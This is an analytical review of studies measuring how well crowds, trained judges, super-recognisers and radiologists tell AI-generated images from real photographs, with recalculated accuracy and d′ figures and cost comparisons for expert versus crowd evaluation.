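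A search for copied training pictures found that most of the generators trained on CIFAR-10 had reproduced some almost pixel for pixel. It found no conclusive case of this in generators trained on ImageNet, faces or bedrooms. For ImageNet and bedrooms, it found some looser copies, with the same content but different pixels, and put them at less than 0.5% of the pictures from the generator DiT. Some of these may not be copies, because they came from categories whose training pictures look much alike. The search also wasn't designed to find pictures assembled from parts of several photographs.

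The measure needs tuning by hand for each collection, so Stein and colleagues advise against ranking generators by it. But the fully automatic alternatives did worse. The researchers tested two scores for copying, AuthPct and C_T, by replacing the training pictures with test pictures that the generators had never seen. A score that detects copying should have changed sharply, but both stayed almost the same, so they were mostly measuring something else. A third score, which the researchers couldn't check this way, agreed poorly with the copies they had found.

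On CIFAR-10, the more complex generators tended to copy more. Two that copied less, ResFlow and NVAE, also had the lowest human error rates of the thirteen, at 8.8% and 13.1%. Copying may therefore have inflated the others' scores, but a modest amount would barely change them. People judged 45.6% of the pictures from LSGM-ODE, the highest scorer, to be real, compared with 58.3% of the photographs. Replacing one in twenty of LSGM-ODE's pictures with a training photograph would raise its error rate by only 0.3 percentage points, less than a third of the standard error.

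## Public web tests: fifty thousand volunteers, and why the scores differ

Instead of recruiting judges, some researchers put a single-image test on a public website, where people take it out of curiosity. The largest of these tests ran at Northwestern University in 2024. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* reports 749,828 answers to it from 50,444 people, who were right about three times in four. In a smaller public test in 2025, people did barely better than chance. The two results are compatible because the tests used very different pictures.

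### How the Northwestern test worked

The pictures showed people, alone or in groups. The team collected 149 real photographs, confirmed details such as the photographer and publisher, and wrote prompts for similar scenes. They used three diffusion models, Midjourney, Adobe Firefly and Stable Diffusion, to make more than 3,000 images and kept the 450 that looked most like photographs. Stable Diffusion took the most work. The team combined several versions of it and added programs that found and redrew faces and hands.

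Visitors learned the correct answer after every image. From the sixth image on, the exposure time was random: 1, 5, 10 or 20 seconds, or no limit.

As an attention check, the team included an obviously generated image and discarded the answers of anyone who called it real. This doesn't catch much, because someone clicking at random would pass half the time and someone who called every picture generated would always pass. Visitors could also tick a box if they had seen an image before, and the team excluded those answers, about 2% of the total.

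Participants could stop whenever they liked. Three-quarters of them judged 16 images or fewer, and one judged 502. In the main phase, from February to June 2024, 37,568 people gave 539,749 answers. In a second phase that summer, 3,787 people gave 83,577. The two phases together have 17% fewer answers than the headline total. The paper doesn't explain the gap, though its exclusions could account for most of it.

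### What people got right

In the main phase, people recognised 76% of the generated images and 74% of the photographs, which gives a pooled d′ of about 1.3. These averages leave out every image that people judged correctly more than 90% of the time (68 generated and 4 real), because the team wanted to study images that left some doubt. The excluded generated images scored between 90% and 99%. If they averaged 94%, the figure for all 450 would be

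$$\frac{382 \times 76\% + 68 \times 94\%}{450} \approx 79\%$$

The figure for photographs would rise by only half a point. The exclusion therefore lowers the average by about three points. The effect is modest, but removing easy images and no hard ones can only lower the average.

Kellogg Insight's *Are We Any Good at Spotting AI Fakes?* (2025), the university's own summary of the research, gives an even higher figure of about five images in six, or 83%. Adding the easy images back doesn't raise accuracy that far, but 83% is close to people's accuracy on generated images when they had 20 seconds or more.

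Even with half a million answers, the 95% interval for accuracy on generated images runs from 74% to 77%. Almost all of that uncertainty comes from differences between the images. Accuracy on individual images ranged from 32% to 99%, and the interval implies a standard deviation of about 15 points between them. More visitors judging the same images would not have narrowed the interval.

Visitors answered "generated" 63% of the time on their first images, which the paper attributes to a bias that wore off after a few images. The high rate may partly reflect the mix of images, because until May the team didn't balance real and generated ones, and three-quarters of the pool was generated. Someone who recognises 76% of generated images and 74% of real ones would call 64% of that pool generated without favouring either answer. The decline over the next few images is better evidence of an early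 bias than the 63%.

People correctly identified 72% of both photographs and generated images after viewing them for one second, and 77% after five seconds. Beyond that, accuracy on photographs stopped improving, while accuracy on generated images rose to 80% at ten seconds and 82% at twenty. Unlimited time did not raise it further. A longer look can reveal a flaw that shows an image was generated, but a photograph seldom contains anything that proves it is real.

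According to the paper, people identified 43% of the generated images "below random chance" at one second, and 17% with unlimited time. These shares are hard to reconcile with the averages. If accuracy was 50% or lower on 43% of the images, it would have to average at least 89% on the rest for an overall figure of 72%, and the team had already removed the images above 90%. The shares presumably measure something else, such as images whose accuracy wasn't clearly different from 50%, but even that would fit the averages poorly.

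### Scenes and flaws

The paper concludes that accuracy rises with scene complexity, because a simple portrait has fewer places where errors can appear. Its figures only partly support this.

| Scene | Generated images recognised | Photographs recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Portraits | 72.7% | 71.1% |
| One person, full figure | 77.2% | 75.5% |
| Posed groups | 76.2% | 76.7% |
| Candid groups | 73.4% | 74.8% |

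Generated images of candid groups, the most complex scenes, were almost as hard to identify as portraits. The published intervals are mostly under a point wide, but they are based on the number of answers, and each type of scene had far fewer images than answers. With a standard deviation of 15 points between images and about 90 images per type, each average has a standard error of about 1.6 points. The gap between portraits and full figures is therefore probably real, but most of the other gaps could be due to chance.

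The team may also have hidden a stronger effect by trying each scene until it looked convincing, which gave difficult scenes more attempts. Stable Diffusion did so badly on groups that three-quarters of its images in the test were portraits.

The researchers labelled the flaws in the 218 generated images that people recognised as generated less than 80% of the time. They found functional mistakes, such as slack guitar strings or a strap that merges into a jacket, in 59% of these images, wrong anatomy in 51%, and a glossy or cinematic style in 39%. Average accuracy was 64% or 65% for all three kinds of flaw. When viewing time went from one second to unlimited, accuracy rose by 18 points on images with functional mistakes, compared with 11 points for the other two kinds.

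People seem to look for bad anatomy first. Visitors mentioned it in 61% of their written comments and functional mistakes in 21%. The comparison is rough because a language model sorted the comments, and they weren't limited to the 218 hard images.

### Images that nobody had picked

The 450 images were the best the team could get, so the 76% describes how well people do against someone who takes time to get a convincing image. The second phase measured how much that extra effort had contributed. The researchers took 39 of the 450 images, ranging from easy to hard, and ran each image's prompt through the same generator at least 11 more times. They put all 482 results on the site without discarding any.

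The picked images were harder to recognise as generated than 408 of the 482 new ones, or 85%. Choosing the most convincing of every five or six attempts would give about the same result. But for 21 of the 39 prompts, at least one new image was as hard to recognise as the picked one. A dozen attempts therefore usually included a good fake, although a person still had to pick it out.

| Accuracy on the picked image | Extra accuracy on new images from the same prompt |
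|---|---|
| 30–50% | 31 points |
| 50–60% | 23 |
| 60–70% | 11 |
| 70–80% | 8 |
| Over 80% | 4 |

The top row exaggerates how much careful selection helps. An image that fools most people is an exceptional result for its prompt, so almost any replacement will be easier to recognise as generated, whoever chose the original. By the same logic, replacements for the easiest images should have been harder to recognise than the originals, but they were 4 points easier, so selection helped even there.

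The five rows average about 15 points, but this average gives too much weight to hard images. Most of the 450 images belonged near the bottom of the table, where selection made a difference of 4 to 8 points. If the pattern holds for the whole set, people would have recognised roughly 85% of unselected images from these generators.

Picking the images lowered viewers' accuracy by 8 points for Midjourney, 17 for Stable Diffusion and 19 for Firefly. The prompt also mattered. A request for a blond woman's faculty portrait repeatedly produced convincing pictures, while one for a family photo with an astronaut and two toddlers repeatedly produced bad ones. Across the 39 prompts, accuracy on the picked image had a correlation of 0.53 with average accuracy on its replacements.

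### Two portrait tests, 31 points apart

Adrien Pavão made the test in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* deliberately hard. He took captions of real photographs of men and women, gave each one to Midjourney v7 several times, and picked the most realistic results by hand. In total, 165 people completed 233 sessions of 20 images. They classified 54% of the images correctly: 55.8% of the photographs and 51.8% of the generated images.

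Session scores had a standard deviation of 14 points, while luck alone would produce 11 on 20 images, so people probably differed somewhat in skill. Pavão defends the selection by arguing that people who post generated pictures online also choose their best ones. That is fair, but a test of selected images can't fully support the title's claim.

*Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026) first reported the experiment from which Kim and colleagues later took their human results. From August 2025 to January 2026, 1,664 unpaid adults judged 20 portraits each, and 85.2% of their answers were correct. To make the generated portraits, the researchers showed ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3 the same 70 real faces. Each model wrote a prompt to recreate each face, then generated one portrait from it. The paper doesn't mention selecting the best images. The researchers put a small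 white patch in the corner of every image, real or generated, to hide any marks that might reveal its source.

In both tests, unpaid visitors judged single images of people with no time limit, and the generators were ones available in 2025. Differences between the judges are unlikely to explain a gap of 31 points. Pavão recruited through personal and professional contacts, who were probably more familiar with AI than average, and he expected this to raise their scores.

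Selection probably explains much of the gap, but the generators and the style of the pictures also differed. Many of Kim and Kim's participants said they had looked for a painting-like appearance or odd texture. Among phone users, those who looked at texture scored about 4 points higher than people of the same age and sex who otherwise used the same cues. If most of a generator's portraits share a recognisable look, judges don't have to find a separate flaw in each one.

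### Microsoft's quiz and a laboratory test

*How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, 2025) analysed a week of play in August 2024 from Microsoft's online game "Real or Not". About 12,500 people gave some 287,000 answers and were right 62% of the time. The paper also reports 17,340 completed games of 15 images, which would make only about 260,000 answers. The images came from DALL-E 3, Midjourney v6, several other diffusion models and an older GAN that makes faces. The team deliberately mixed easy and hard images.

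Two-thirds of the pictures were generated, so a player who called everything generated would have scored about 67%, more than the real players did. The paper instead compares their result with flipping a coin and describes it as slightly better. Players recognised 63% of generated images and about 60% of photographs, calculated from the published counts. That gives a d′ of about 0.6, so they had some ability to tell the two apart.

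The GAN faces fooled people more than half the time, although the technique was a decade old, and so did photographs in which a diffusion model had replaced one object. Roca and colleagues think that people have learned to recognise the polished, studio-like look of DALL-E 3 and Midjourney, and that pictures resembling amateur snapshots are harder to judge. The hardest picture was a real photograph of US troops in Afghanistan, which only 12.6% of players judged to be real.

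Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, tested 192 people in a quiet room on a standard 4K display. One group judged everyday scenes and got 69% right, while the other judged war, disasters, politics and similar subjects and got 60% right. These figures can't be compared with those from the web tests, because each averages results from before and after a short lesson, and two-thirds of the images were degraded copies. The researchers made the copies by sending images through social media, or by printing, projecting or displaying them and then capturing them again.

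Before the lesson, people scored 73% on the original images of everyday scenes and 65% on those of special subjects. The subject may not fully explain this difference, because the special scenes came only from Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux.1, while the everyday set included older and weaker generators, some of them GANs. People who judged the special scenes recognised 46% of the original fakes, but only 23% after the images had passed through social media.

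Afterwards, 89% of that group said that when in doubt they tended to assume a picture was generated, but their answers had leaned the other way. They had accepted 84% of the original photographs and more than half of the fakes as real, which suggests that people's own reports of their bias are unreliable.

### Same prompts, six generators

The clearest comparison of recent generators is a web test using the kinds of photographs people submit in legal disputes, such as dented cars, spoiled food and receipts. For *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) had a language model describe 200 real photographs and gave each description to six generators. They kept the first valid image from each generator, even if it looked fake. Excluding the 5% of answers that were "unsure", 136 volunteers were right 64.8% of the time in sessions of 20 images. They correctly identified 64.2%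 of the real photographs. The last two columns below are calculated from that figure and the published detection rates.

| Generator | Generated images recognised | Correct, if half are real | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro-Image | 48.5% | 56% | 0.3 |
| Flux-2-Max | 51.0% | 58% | 0.4 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 52.5% | 58% | 0.4 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image | 62.4% | 63% | 0.7 |
| Hunyuan-Image-3.0 | 83.1% | 74% | 1.3 |
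| Qwen-Image-Plus | 93.0% | 79% | 1.8 |

The volunteers could still tell Gemini-3-Pro-Image's pictures from real photographs a little. They called its pictures fake 48.5% of the time, but real photographs only 36% of the time. With about 220 answers per generator, that difference of nearly 13 points is about three and a half standard errors if the answers are independent. Tan and colleagues call the results for the two strongest generators indistinguishable from chance, which would be right if people had also called half of the real photographs fake.

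The volunteers could not zoom in, and the pictures were at most 450 pixels high, so larger images might have been easier to classify. The prompts also specified the flaws of ordinary snapshots, such as poor lighting and clutter. This removed the studio look that Roca and colleagues think makes many generated images recognizable.

In this test, the slowest fifth of answers were right 61% of the time and the fastest fifth 72%. Pavão found the opposite, with slower answers more often correct. When people choose how long to look, either pattern can appear, because they spend longer on pictures they can't decide about but also notice more when they look longer. The Northwestern test set the viewing time at random, so it is much better evidence that a longer look helps.

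### Better generators or harder pictures

The scores don't consistently rise or fall with the generators' dates. All rows below are from single-image tests. The d′ values are calculated from pooled answers, and the rows for Li and colleagues cover only original images before the lesson.

| Test | Generators | Choice of images | Judges | Real images correct | Generated images correct | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
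| Northwestern, main phase | Midjourney, Firefly, Stable Diffusion | Best 450 of over 3,000 | 37,568 volunteers | 74% | 76% | 1.3 |
| Roca and colleagues | Several diffusion models, GAN faces | Mix of easy and hard | About 12,500 volunteers | 60% | 63% | 0.6 |
| Li and colleagues, everyday | Many, old and new | Mixed sources, some hand-picked | 192 people in a laboratory, both groups | 82% | 65% | 1.3 |
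| Li and colleagues, special | Stable Diffusion 3.5, Flux.1 | Filtered by program | (as above) | 84% | 46% | 0.9 |
| Kim and Kim | ChatGPT-4o, Imagen 3 | One per real face | 1,664 volunteers | 86% | 85% | 2.1 |
| Pavão | Midjourney v7 | Most realistic of several | 165 volunteers | 56% | 52% | 0.2 |
| Tan and colleagues | Six recent models | One per prompt, none rejected | 136 volunteers | 64% | 65% | 0.8 |

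Only two of these experiments isolate a cause. In Northwestern's second phase, the generator and prompt stayed the same, and changing only the selection made a difference of 4 to 31 points. In the test by Tan and colleagues, the prompts stayed the same and nobody selected images, yet detection varied by 44.5 points between generators. Either effect is large enough to account for most of the gaps in the table, so comparing two rows can't show which one is responsible.

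The Northwestern team picked hard images and Microsoft's team didn't, yet the Northwestern visitors did much better in the same year, on images from some of the same generators, so image selection doesn't always explain the ranking either. Subject matter may be part of the reason, because Microsoft's players did best on people and worst on natural and urban scenes, and the Northwestern images all showed people. The Northwestern visitors also learned the right answer after every image.

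Scores were also low in an earlier study, *Seeing is not always believing* (2023). Participants recognised 66.9% of real photographs and mistook 44.2% of generated images for real ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.6, the same as in Microsoft's quiz. According to Li and colleagues, the test had 50 participants and used generated images only from Midjourney.

Epoch AI, a research group, has better evidence that detection has declined over time. Das reports in *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time* that US adults identify images from early Midjourney models about 71% of the time, but images from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time. If the images were chosen in a similar way for old and new models, better generators explain the 17-point fall. Tan and colleagues found similar detection rates, between 48.5% and 52.5%, for their three strongest generators.

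Untrained people now recognise about half of the pictures from the leading generators as generated, even when nobody has picked out the most convincing ones. Because they also reject some real photographs, they would be right a little under 60% of the time on an even mix of real and generated images. They do far better on weaker models in current use and on portraits with a recognisable style. The generators Tan and colleagues tested are older than GPT-Image-2 and MAI-Image-2.6, so accuracy on the best models of late 2026 is probably lower.

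News quizzes add little to this evidence. CBS News' *Can you spot an AI image?* (2026) describes a reporter who got three of twelve images right. About one in fourteen people guessing at random would get three or fewer. It also cites a survey in which Americans did about as well as chance, but that survey came from an identity-verification company, which stands to gain if people distrust their eyes.

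### Volunteers instead of paid workers

At HYPE's rate of two cents per judgement, the Northwestern answers would have cost about $15,000 before fees. Collecting that many added little to the precision of the average, but about 900 answers per image measure accuracy on each image to within 3 points. Researchers can therefore see which pictures fool people and how the result changes with exposure time, which they could not do with thirty paid judges.

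Volunteers may also look more carefully than paid workers. Pavão's users spent an average of 7.3 seconds on each image and Kim and Kim's participants about 3, while Stein and colleagues' paid judges spent one or two. A paid worker earns more per hour by finishing quickly, and a bored volunteer can leave.

The main drawback is that many volunteers leave before finishing. Of the 205 people who started the test by Tan and colleagues, 69 didn't finish, and the results exclude them. If people who find the task hard are more likely to give up, the remaining scores are too high. The Northwestern team partly addressed this by comparing people on their first ten images, but that still leaves out everyone who stopped sooner. Among the 15,205 who got that far, 34% had at least nine right. If everyone had the same 75% chance of getting each image right, 24% would do so by luck.

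Researchers also have little control over who takes a public test or how they view the pictures. The Northwestern team collected no ages or other personal details, so nobody can adjust its 76% to match the general population. Kim and Kim did collect such details, and found that scores varied with device as well as age. The four-fifths of their participants who used phones scored 3.7 points lower than those on computers. Scores also fell faster with age on phones, by 0.6 points per year compared with 0.2 on computers. People chose their own device, however, so the screen may not be the cause. On a paid platform, researchers can set age quotas and require a computer, but in a public test they can only record age and device and report the scores separately.

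## Trained and expert judges against the crowd

A developer who wants to know whether a generator still has visible flaws could ask a few experts instead of a crowd. The experts might be the people who built the generator, people with some training in spotting fakes, people who are unusually good at recognising faces, or specialists in what the images show, such as radiologists.

People who build a generator are much better than the crowd at spotting its images. Salimans and colleagues were right over 95% of the time on images from their own generator, while Mechanical Turk workers were right 78.7% of the time. A general background in AI seems to help much less. *Generating Synthetic Human Blastocyst Images for In-Vitro Fertilization Blastocyst Grading* (2025) describes a test with generated pictures of human embryos. Four embryologists were right 59% to 64% of the time, depending on the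 version of the generator. People with backgrounds in AI and computing but not embryology scored near chance.

### Short lessons and gifted judges

Nightingale and Farid (2022) ran the best-known training experiment, reported in *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy*. They took 400 StyleGAN2 faces and 400 real ones matched for age, race, gender and overall appearance, and showed them one at a time to 315 paid participants. Each person judged 128 faces, according to Lancaster University's *AI generated faces are MORE trustworthy than real faces say researchers*. These participants were right 48.2% of the time. Another 219 people, who were taught about common flaws in generated faces and then told after each answer whether it was right, scored 59.0%. If neither group leaned towards one answer, d′ rose from about −0.1 to 0.5. The trained group received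 both the lesson and the feedback, so the experiment can't show which of them helped.

Lessons can improve people's overall accuracy while making them worse at recognizing real faces. Kamali and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Chen and others in which lessons raised accuracy on generated faces by nearly 20 points but lowered it on real faces by 5. On an even mix of the two, overall accuracy would rise by about 7 points.

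Gray and colleagues gave a similar lesson to super-recognisers, who had scored at least two standard deviations above average on three or more tests of face memory and matching. The five-minute lesson pointed out flaws in six generated faces, such as a tooth in the exact middle of the mouth, and included ten practice faces with feedback. Separate groups took the single-image test with and without the lesson. The figures for real faces below are calculated from each group's average d′ and c, and could be off by a few points.

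| Judges | Generated faces recognised | Real faces accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super-recognisers, no lesson | 41% | 63% | 0.02 | +0.32 |
| Super-recognisers, after lesson | 64% | 64% | 0.74 | −0.02 |
| Prolific workers, no lesson | 31% | 54% | −0.49 | +0.34 |
| Prolific workers, after lesson | 51% | 49% | −0.07 | 0.00 |

After the lesson, the workers caught 20 percentage points more of the generated faces and accepted about 5 points fewer of the real ones, almost the same gain and loss as in Chen's experiment. Their d′ rose only to about zero, which means they no longer judged generated faces to be real more often than real faces, but did no better than chance. The super-recognisers caught 23 points more of the generated faces without losing accuracy on real ones.

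Gray and colleagues reasoned that if super-recognisers already relied on rendering flaws, a lesson about such flaws would help them less than other people. The lesson helped them at least as much, so they probably use some other cue. Effort doesn't explain their advantage either, because unpaid volunteers of ordinary ability spent as long on each face as the super-recognisers but scored no better than the paid workers.

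People who had taken the lesson also spent about twice as long on each face (4.3 seconds instead of 2.2 for super-recognisers, 3.0 instead of 1.6 for workers), so some of the benefit may come simply from looking longer.

### The intelligence analysts

Kamali and colleagues tested whether training could help professionals without making them reject real photographs. Their 32 analysts judged 40 images, attended a 30-minute talk with 50 generated images and seven real ones, and then judged 40 more. Half the analysts saw set A before the talk and set B after it, and the other half saw them in the opposite order. The images came from the Northwestern web test's pool.

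The paper's figures for the gain in accuracy come from a misread regression. It reports a rise of 9 points from a baseline of 72%, and attributes most of this to real photographs, with a gain of 14.2 points on those and a non-significant 4 points on generated images. This result would be unusual and welcome if it were correct.

Suppose untrained analysts would score A on the first set and B on the second, and the talk adds t to either. The two groups' scores then change by

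$$(B - A) + t \qquad \text{and} \qquad (A - B) + t$$

The average of the two changes is t, the effect of the talk. The difference between them is 2(A − B), which does not depend on t. Kamali and colleagues report this difference (the "interaction" in their regression) as the training effect, but it mostly measures how much easier one set was than the other. Their table of coefficients gives enough information to calculate the average.

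| Images | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 64.0% | 67.0% | +3.0 |
| Generated images | 77.5% | 85.5% | +8.0 |
| All | 70.0% | 75.5% | +5.5 |

Two other results in the paper support the corrected figures. Analysts with no experience of digital forensics improved by 9.2 points on average, those with less than a year by 5.4, and those with more than a year by 2.0. The groups were about equal in size, so the overall gain should be about 5.5 points. The response bias also moved slightly towards "generated" (c fell by 0.12), whereas a gain of 14 points on real photographs and 4 on generated images would have moved it towards "real".

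The talk helped, mainly with generated images, and there is no sign that it reduced accuracy on real ones. The 3-point gain on photographs is within its standard error of roughly 3.5 points. The paper's most striking detail, a 39.8-point improvement on portraits, is another interaction and probably means that the portraits in one set were about 20 points easier.

Every analyst heard the talk, so some of the 5.5-point gain may come from practice on the first 40 images. Public visitors to the Northwestern site were right about three times in four, though unlike the analysts they learned the answer after each image. The analysts reached that level only after the talk, although they spent an average of 27 seconds on each image.

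### Radiologists and other specialists

In medical images, the flaws may be invisible to anyone without the right training. Wong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Eyes Tell the Truth*, tested 16 radiologists on 30 real chest X-rays and 30 from RoentGen, a diffusion model built for chest X-rays. Another radiologist had already removed the generated ones with significant unrealistic features. The 16 first diagnosed all 60 without knowing that any were generated. About ten days later, they judged which were real, and got 86% of the real X-rays and 74% of the generated ones right. (Elsewhere the paper gives 79% and 81%, which leads to the same d′ of 1.7.)

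Scores were somewhat lower on a larger set of X-rays. In an experiment by Mickael Tordjman and others, 17 radiologists from six countries judged 154 X-rays, half of them made by ChatGPT-4o. They were right 75% of the time, according to the Radiological Society of North America's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026). Individual scores ranged from 58% to 92% and did not correlate with years of experience. Before anyone told them about the fakes, only seven of the 17 had noticed that some images were AI-generated.

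The same radiologists averaged 70% on another 110 chest X-rays, half of them from RoentGen. The confidence interval for that average was 62% to 78%, according to the paper's abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *AI-Generated Medical Images Deceive Even Top Radiologists*. RSNA gives those figures as the range of individual scores, which must have been wider. Wong's radiologists had averaged 80% on images from the same generator, and chance could explain the difference.

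Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, had four radiologists judge 320 real X-rays and 1,280 generated by two newer models, GPT-Image-2 and Gemini-3-Pro-Image. The radiologists caught only 45.0% of the generated images but accepted 92.4% of the real ones, so the low detection rate partly reflects a strong lean towards "real" (c of +0.78). Nobody had told them that four in five images were generated. Their sensitivity (d′) was 1.3. A judge with that sensitivity and no bias would be right 74% of the time, about the same as Tordjman's radiologists on ChatGPT-4o.

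Detection also depended on how the images were generated. Radiologists caught 56% of the model's X-rays when it had only a written description, but 34% when it also had a healthy person's real X-ray to alter.

A follow-up shows that much of the failure was reluctance to answer "generated". Wang and colleagues showed each radiologist the altered X-rays they had missed, each paired with a real one, and the radiologists picked the fake 82% of the time. The most experienced, with 20 years in the profession, was correct in 98% of pairs and could evidently see a difference in nearly every image previously accepted as real. The least experienced was correct in 61% of pairs with GPT-Image-2's X-rays and 78% with Gemini's.

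None of these experiments included people without medical training. In *Experts fail to reliably detect AI-generated histological data*, Hartung, Reuter and colleagues (2024) compared 526 German undergraduates who had worked with tissue images to 290 who had never seen one. Each student judged eight real microscope images of mouse kidneys and eight made with Stable Diffusion. The "experts" of the title were therefore mostly students, and experienced pathologists might do better.

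| Judges | Images | Generated recognised | Real accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues' 16 radiologists | Chest X-rays | 74% | 86% | 1.7 |
| Tordjman's 17 radiologists | X-rays by ChatGPT-4o | 75% overall | | 1.3 |
| Wang and colleagues' 4 radiologists | Chest X-rays | 45% | 92% | 1.3 |
| Hartung and colleagues' trained students | Kidney tissue | 69% | 69% | 1.0 |
| Hartung and colleagues' untrained students | Kidney tissue | 55% | 54% | 0.2 |

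Training in the subject raised the students' sensitivity more than fourfold. It helped equally with real and generated images, so it didn't just make them more suspicious. The training took years rather than minutes. Specialists in other fields score similarly. In *Assessing realism of artificial intelligence-generated colorectal polyp images*, 53 endoscopists correctly identified 66% of generated images and 80% of real ones, for a d′ of about 1.3.

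### Verdicts from a group

Wong and colleagues also combined their radiologists' answers by majority vote, without letting them discuss the images. The group was right on 58 of the 60 X-rays (96.7%), although its members averaged 80%. The abstract's statement that radiologists identified 96.6% of the generated images as fake refers to this vote, while the typical radiologist missed a quarter of those images.

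Voting improves accuracy when most people are right about most images and they make different mistakes. If most people are wrong, voting lowers accuracy. Gray and colleagues' untrained workers correctly picked the generated face in 42% of pairs. If every pair were equally hard, a majority of 15 such workers would be right only about a quarter of the time.

Discussion could in principle do more than a vote, since one person can point out what the others have missed. On the Reddit forum r/RealOrAI, members post pictures, videos or sound clips for others to judge, and anyone who calls one AI-generated has to explain why. Some posters already know the answer and are testing the others. After 12 hours, a program summarises the comments as a score between "real" and "AI" and asks the poster for the correct answer.

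*Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now* (Elmas, 2026) reports that the community judged 72.3% of 285 posts correctly. It caught 80% of the generated items but also mislabeled 33% of the real ones as generated, for a d′ of about 1.3. On photographs alone, it was right on 72% of 179 posts.

That score is no better than single visitors achieved in the Northwestern test. The posts may well have been harder, because people choose them as a challenge, and in that case we can't tell from the score how much the discussion added. Commenters can also read each other's answers, so an early mistake may spread, which can't happen in a silent vote. The answers are marked against whatever the poster told the program.

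Elmas found that the odds of the community mislabelling a real post as generated rose by about 16% a month over the year. Its accuracy on generated posts improved at a similar rate, though this fell just short of statistical significance. Overall accuracy didn't change significantly. The community seems to have become more willing to call posts generated, rather than better at telling them from real ones.

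The forum's main advantage may come from evidence outside the picture. Only 4% of the comments that gave reasons tried to trace an item to its source, but that kind of evidence was 4.3 times as common in the summaries of the discussions. Finding the original photograph settles the question, however realistic the picture looks. A judge in a single-image test can't look for the source, so the forum's score doesn't measure only what people can see.

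### What an expert's answer is worth

If experts and crowd workers both answer only "real" or "generated", the number of judgements needed to show that they can tell the difference is roughly proportional to 1/(p − 0.5)², where p is their accuracy. An expert's judgement is therefore worth about

$$R \approx \left(\frac{p_{\text{expert}} - 0.5}{p_{\text{crowd}} - 0.5}\right)^2$$

judgements from the crowd. R is the break-even price ratio. Experts are cheaper if they charge less than R times as much per image. The table uses the fuller sample-size formula given earlier, with 80% power and independent judgements.

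| Images | Crowd | Experts | Judgements needed, crowd | Judgements needed, experts | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, Northwestern pool | Public, 75% | Analysts before the talk, 70% | 23 | 36 | 0.6 |
| CIFAR-10 thumbnails, 2016 | Workers, 78.7% | The generator's makers, 95% | 17 | 5 | 3 |
| Kidney tissue | Untrained students, 54.5% | Trained students, 69.3% | 760 | 40 | 19 |
| StyleGAN3 faces, after a lesson | Workers, 50% | Super-recognisers, 64% | No number is enough | 77 | No limit |

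With the crowd at two cents per judgement, a specialist who takes t seconds per image breaks even at an hourly rate of

$$W = 0.02 \times R \times \frac{3600}{t} = \frac{72R}{t} \text{ dollars}$$

The trained students took about 7.4 seconds per tissue image, so they would break even with the crowd at about $186 an hour. Wong's radiologists took 8 to 9 seconds per X-ray and would break even at about $160 an hour if they had the same advantage over laypeople as the students. With that advantage, a specialist who took 27 seconds, like the analysts, would have to charge less than about $51 an hour. For CIFAR-10 thumbnails, the makers would break even at only about $40 an hour if they took six seconds per image, so the crowd is better value when the flaws are obvious to everyone.

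Experts have the largest advantage on near-perfect generators, because R grows without limit as the crowd's accuracy approaches 50%. Paying for more judgements from the workers in the last row would never reveal what the super-recognisers saw. Training the crowd is sometimes a cheap alternative. Five minutes of training at $12 an hour costs $1 per person, and at the 59% accuracy that Nightingale and Farid's trained participants reached, about 190 independent judgements are enough.

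Getting independent answers is harder with experts than with crowds because a team can seldom find many experts. Forty answers from one specialist show only whether that specialist can tell generated images from real ones. The confidence interval for Tordjman's 17 radiologists implies that their scores had a standard deviation of about 13 points. With four radiologists, as in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, that spread alone would give the average score a standard error of 6.5 points.

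### Rare flaws, and naming them

A team needs fewer answers from an expert who can also point to what is wrong in an image. A single "generated" answer from a crowd worker proves little, because workers say the same about many photographs, so the team has to collect enough answers to tell a real difference from chance. If an expert reports that a strap merges into a jacket, anyone can look and confirm it, so one report is enough.

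Suppose a share f of a generator's images has a certain flaw. Crowd workers notice it in 40% of those images and otherwise call 30% of all images generated, real or not. An expert notices it 80% of the time. (All three percentages are invented.) The flaw then raises the share of generated images that workers call generated by 0.4 × 0.7 × f. If half the images are real, the number of judgements needed to detect this with 80% power is about

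$$n_{\text{crowd}} \approx \frac{67}{f^2}$$

An expert who inspects only generated images has an 80% chance of finding at least one example after

$$n_{\text{expert}} = \frac{\ln 0.2}{\ln(1 - 0.8f)} \approx \frac{2}{f}$$

The break-even price ratio is therefore about 33/f, so it doubles when the flaw is half as common. The table uses the exact formulas. Its last column is based on an expert who takes 27 seconds per image and a crowd that charges two cents.

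| Images with the flaw | Crowd judgements | Expert inspections | Break-even ratio | Break-even hourly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 290 | 4 | 72 | $190 |
| 10% | 6,800 | 20 | 340 | $900 |
| 1% | 660,000 | 201 | 3,300 | $8,800 |

Using the crowd to detect a flaw that appears in one image out of a hundred would cost over $13,000, while an expert would need about an hour and a half.

Most of that advantage comes from the explanation rather than from better perception. If crowd workers had to mark what they had seen, they would need about 40 images to find a flaw that affects 10% of them, only twice as many as the expert. But they would make about a dozen mistaken claims, and someone would have to check them all. A sensible compromise is to have many workers mark suspicious spots and pay an expert to look only at those.

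A named flaw is also more useful to a developer than a percentage, because it identifies something to fix. According to RSNA, radiologists can recognise generated X-rays by overly smooth bones, unnaturally straight spines, lungs that are too symmetrical and clean fractures that often affect only one side of the bone. Specialists can also judge whether an image is accurate as well as realistic. In their diagnoses, Wong's radiologists mentioned the findings in the original medical report for 55% of the real X-rays and 59% of the generated ones. The generated images evidently showed diseases about as recognisably as real ones, even though the radiologists could usually tell that they were fake.

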